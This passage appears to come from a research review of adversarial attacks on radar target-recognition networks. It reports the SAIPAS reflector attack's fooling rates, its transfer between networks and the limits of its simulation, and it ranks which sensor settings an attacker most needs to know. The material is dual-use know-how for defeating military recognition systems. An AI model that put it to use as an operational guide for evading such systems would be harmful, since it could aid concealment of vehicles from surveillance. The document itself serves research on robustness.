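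The attacker still knows the radar's specifications and, in the main test, the victim network itself. The attacker also has measured MSTAR images of the vehicle in its surroundings and adds the simulated echoes to them. *SAIPAS* is therefore not an S2M attack, although it relaxes an assumption that the SAMPLE experiments keep.

In this white-box test, the attack fooled AConvNet on an average of 69.1% of the images it had previously recognised. Randomly chosen arrangements with the same coverage of viewing directions fooled it on 7.4%. This supports the researchers' conclusion that most of the effect comes from exploiting the network rather than simply from adding bright points. As in Peng and colleagues' experiments, the images included some that AConvNet had trained on.

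The researchers also planned the attack with fewer views, spaced about 90 degrees apart instead of 10, and the fooling rate on other views fell to 37.0%. Someone with an accurate simulator could generate as many views as needed, but synthetic views would have to be tested to find out whether they are good enough for planning the attack.

In another experiment, the attacker had an estimate of the viewing angle, and fooling rates rose as the estimate became more precise. They averaged 47.3% when azimuth and elevation could each be wrong by up to 45 degrees, and reached as much as 99.2% when both were known exactly. This is the most direct evidence that knowing the angle helps an attack, but the 99.2% figure is inflated because the researchers tested each perturbation on the image they had used to compute it.

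The experiment with a rough estimate of the angle used fewer simulated reflectors than the main test, a shorter search and a single image for planning. Its results can be compared with one another but not with the main test, so its 47.3%, though lower than the 69.1% for an unknown angle, does not show that a rough estimate is worse than none.

Perturbations computed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet on 76.9% of images, a higher rate than on AConvNet itself. Perturbations from the other four surrogates were less effective on other networks than on the surrogate they were computed on, and MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to fool. All five networks were trained on MSTAR, so these results show measured-to-measured transfer. They do not show whether an arrangement computed on a synthetic surrogate would work from an unknown angle.

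The simulation also leaves out waves that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, and it does not model the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out this blocking may exaggerate the range of angles over which the attack works. A real flight would also involve deviations from the planned path, rough surfaces and other clutter. The calculated arrangement of reflectors is no longer optimal if the vehicle moves relative to its background.

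The version of *SAIPAS* from about October 2026 states that all evaluations in the field remain simulations, and that the literature contains no validated end-to-end physical demonstration of such an attack, in which a radar in flight images the altered scene and a recogniser then misclassifies the vehicle. The success rates above therefore describe how networks respond to computed echoes, and no flight test has shown how closely real echoes would match them.

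### How far the evidence ranks the parameters

Viewing angle is probably the most important sensor parameter for an attacker to know. Large changes in azimuth or depression damaged recognition far more than a change of band or polarisation did, and *SAIPAS* found that attacks improved as the angle became better known. But the recognition tests changed depression by 15 degrees or more, and the *SAIPAS* attack had access to the victim model. Neither result measures how much a small error in the angle would weaken an S2M attack.

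| Setting | Evidence from recognition | Evidence from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Azimuth and elevation | Large losses after large changes | More knowledge helped in a white-box simulation; no S2M test known |
| Frequency band | Moderate loss | None known |
| Polarisation | Moderate loss | None known |
| Bandwidth | Not varied in *ATRNet-STAR* | No isolated test known |
| Image-formation method | Not varied in *ATRNet-STAR* | None known |
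| Cropping and scaling | Position errors can matter, as Scalian's tests suggest | No isolated test known |

Mismatches in band and polarisation matter less for recognition than large angular errors, but the evidence does not show which of the two matters more. *ATRNet-STAR*'s band test left out the city images and had more training data than its polarisation test, so the 4.6-point gap between the best scores on the two tests may have nothing to do with the sensor.

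The last three rows cannot be ranked because they are absent from the attack experiments, but they may not be harmless. The calculations for side lobes and scaling show that an ordinary difference in processing can change some pixels by more than the attack's whole budget. The settings in these rows are also the ones an outsider is least likely to learn.

Bandwidth would be the easiest of them to test. A researcher could discard part of the frequency spectrum of complex measured images and form new images at a coarser resolution, without another flight. To isolate the effect of a bandwidth error, the researcher could train the victims on the coarser images and keep the surrogate at the original resolution. The test would also need a surrogate at the correct, coarser resolution for comparison, because the loss of detail might itself make the victims easier or harder to fool.
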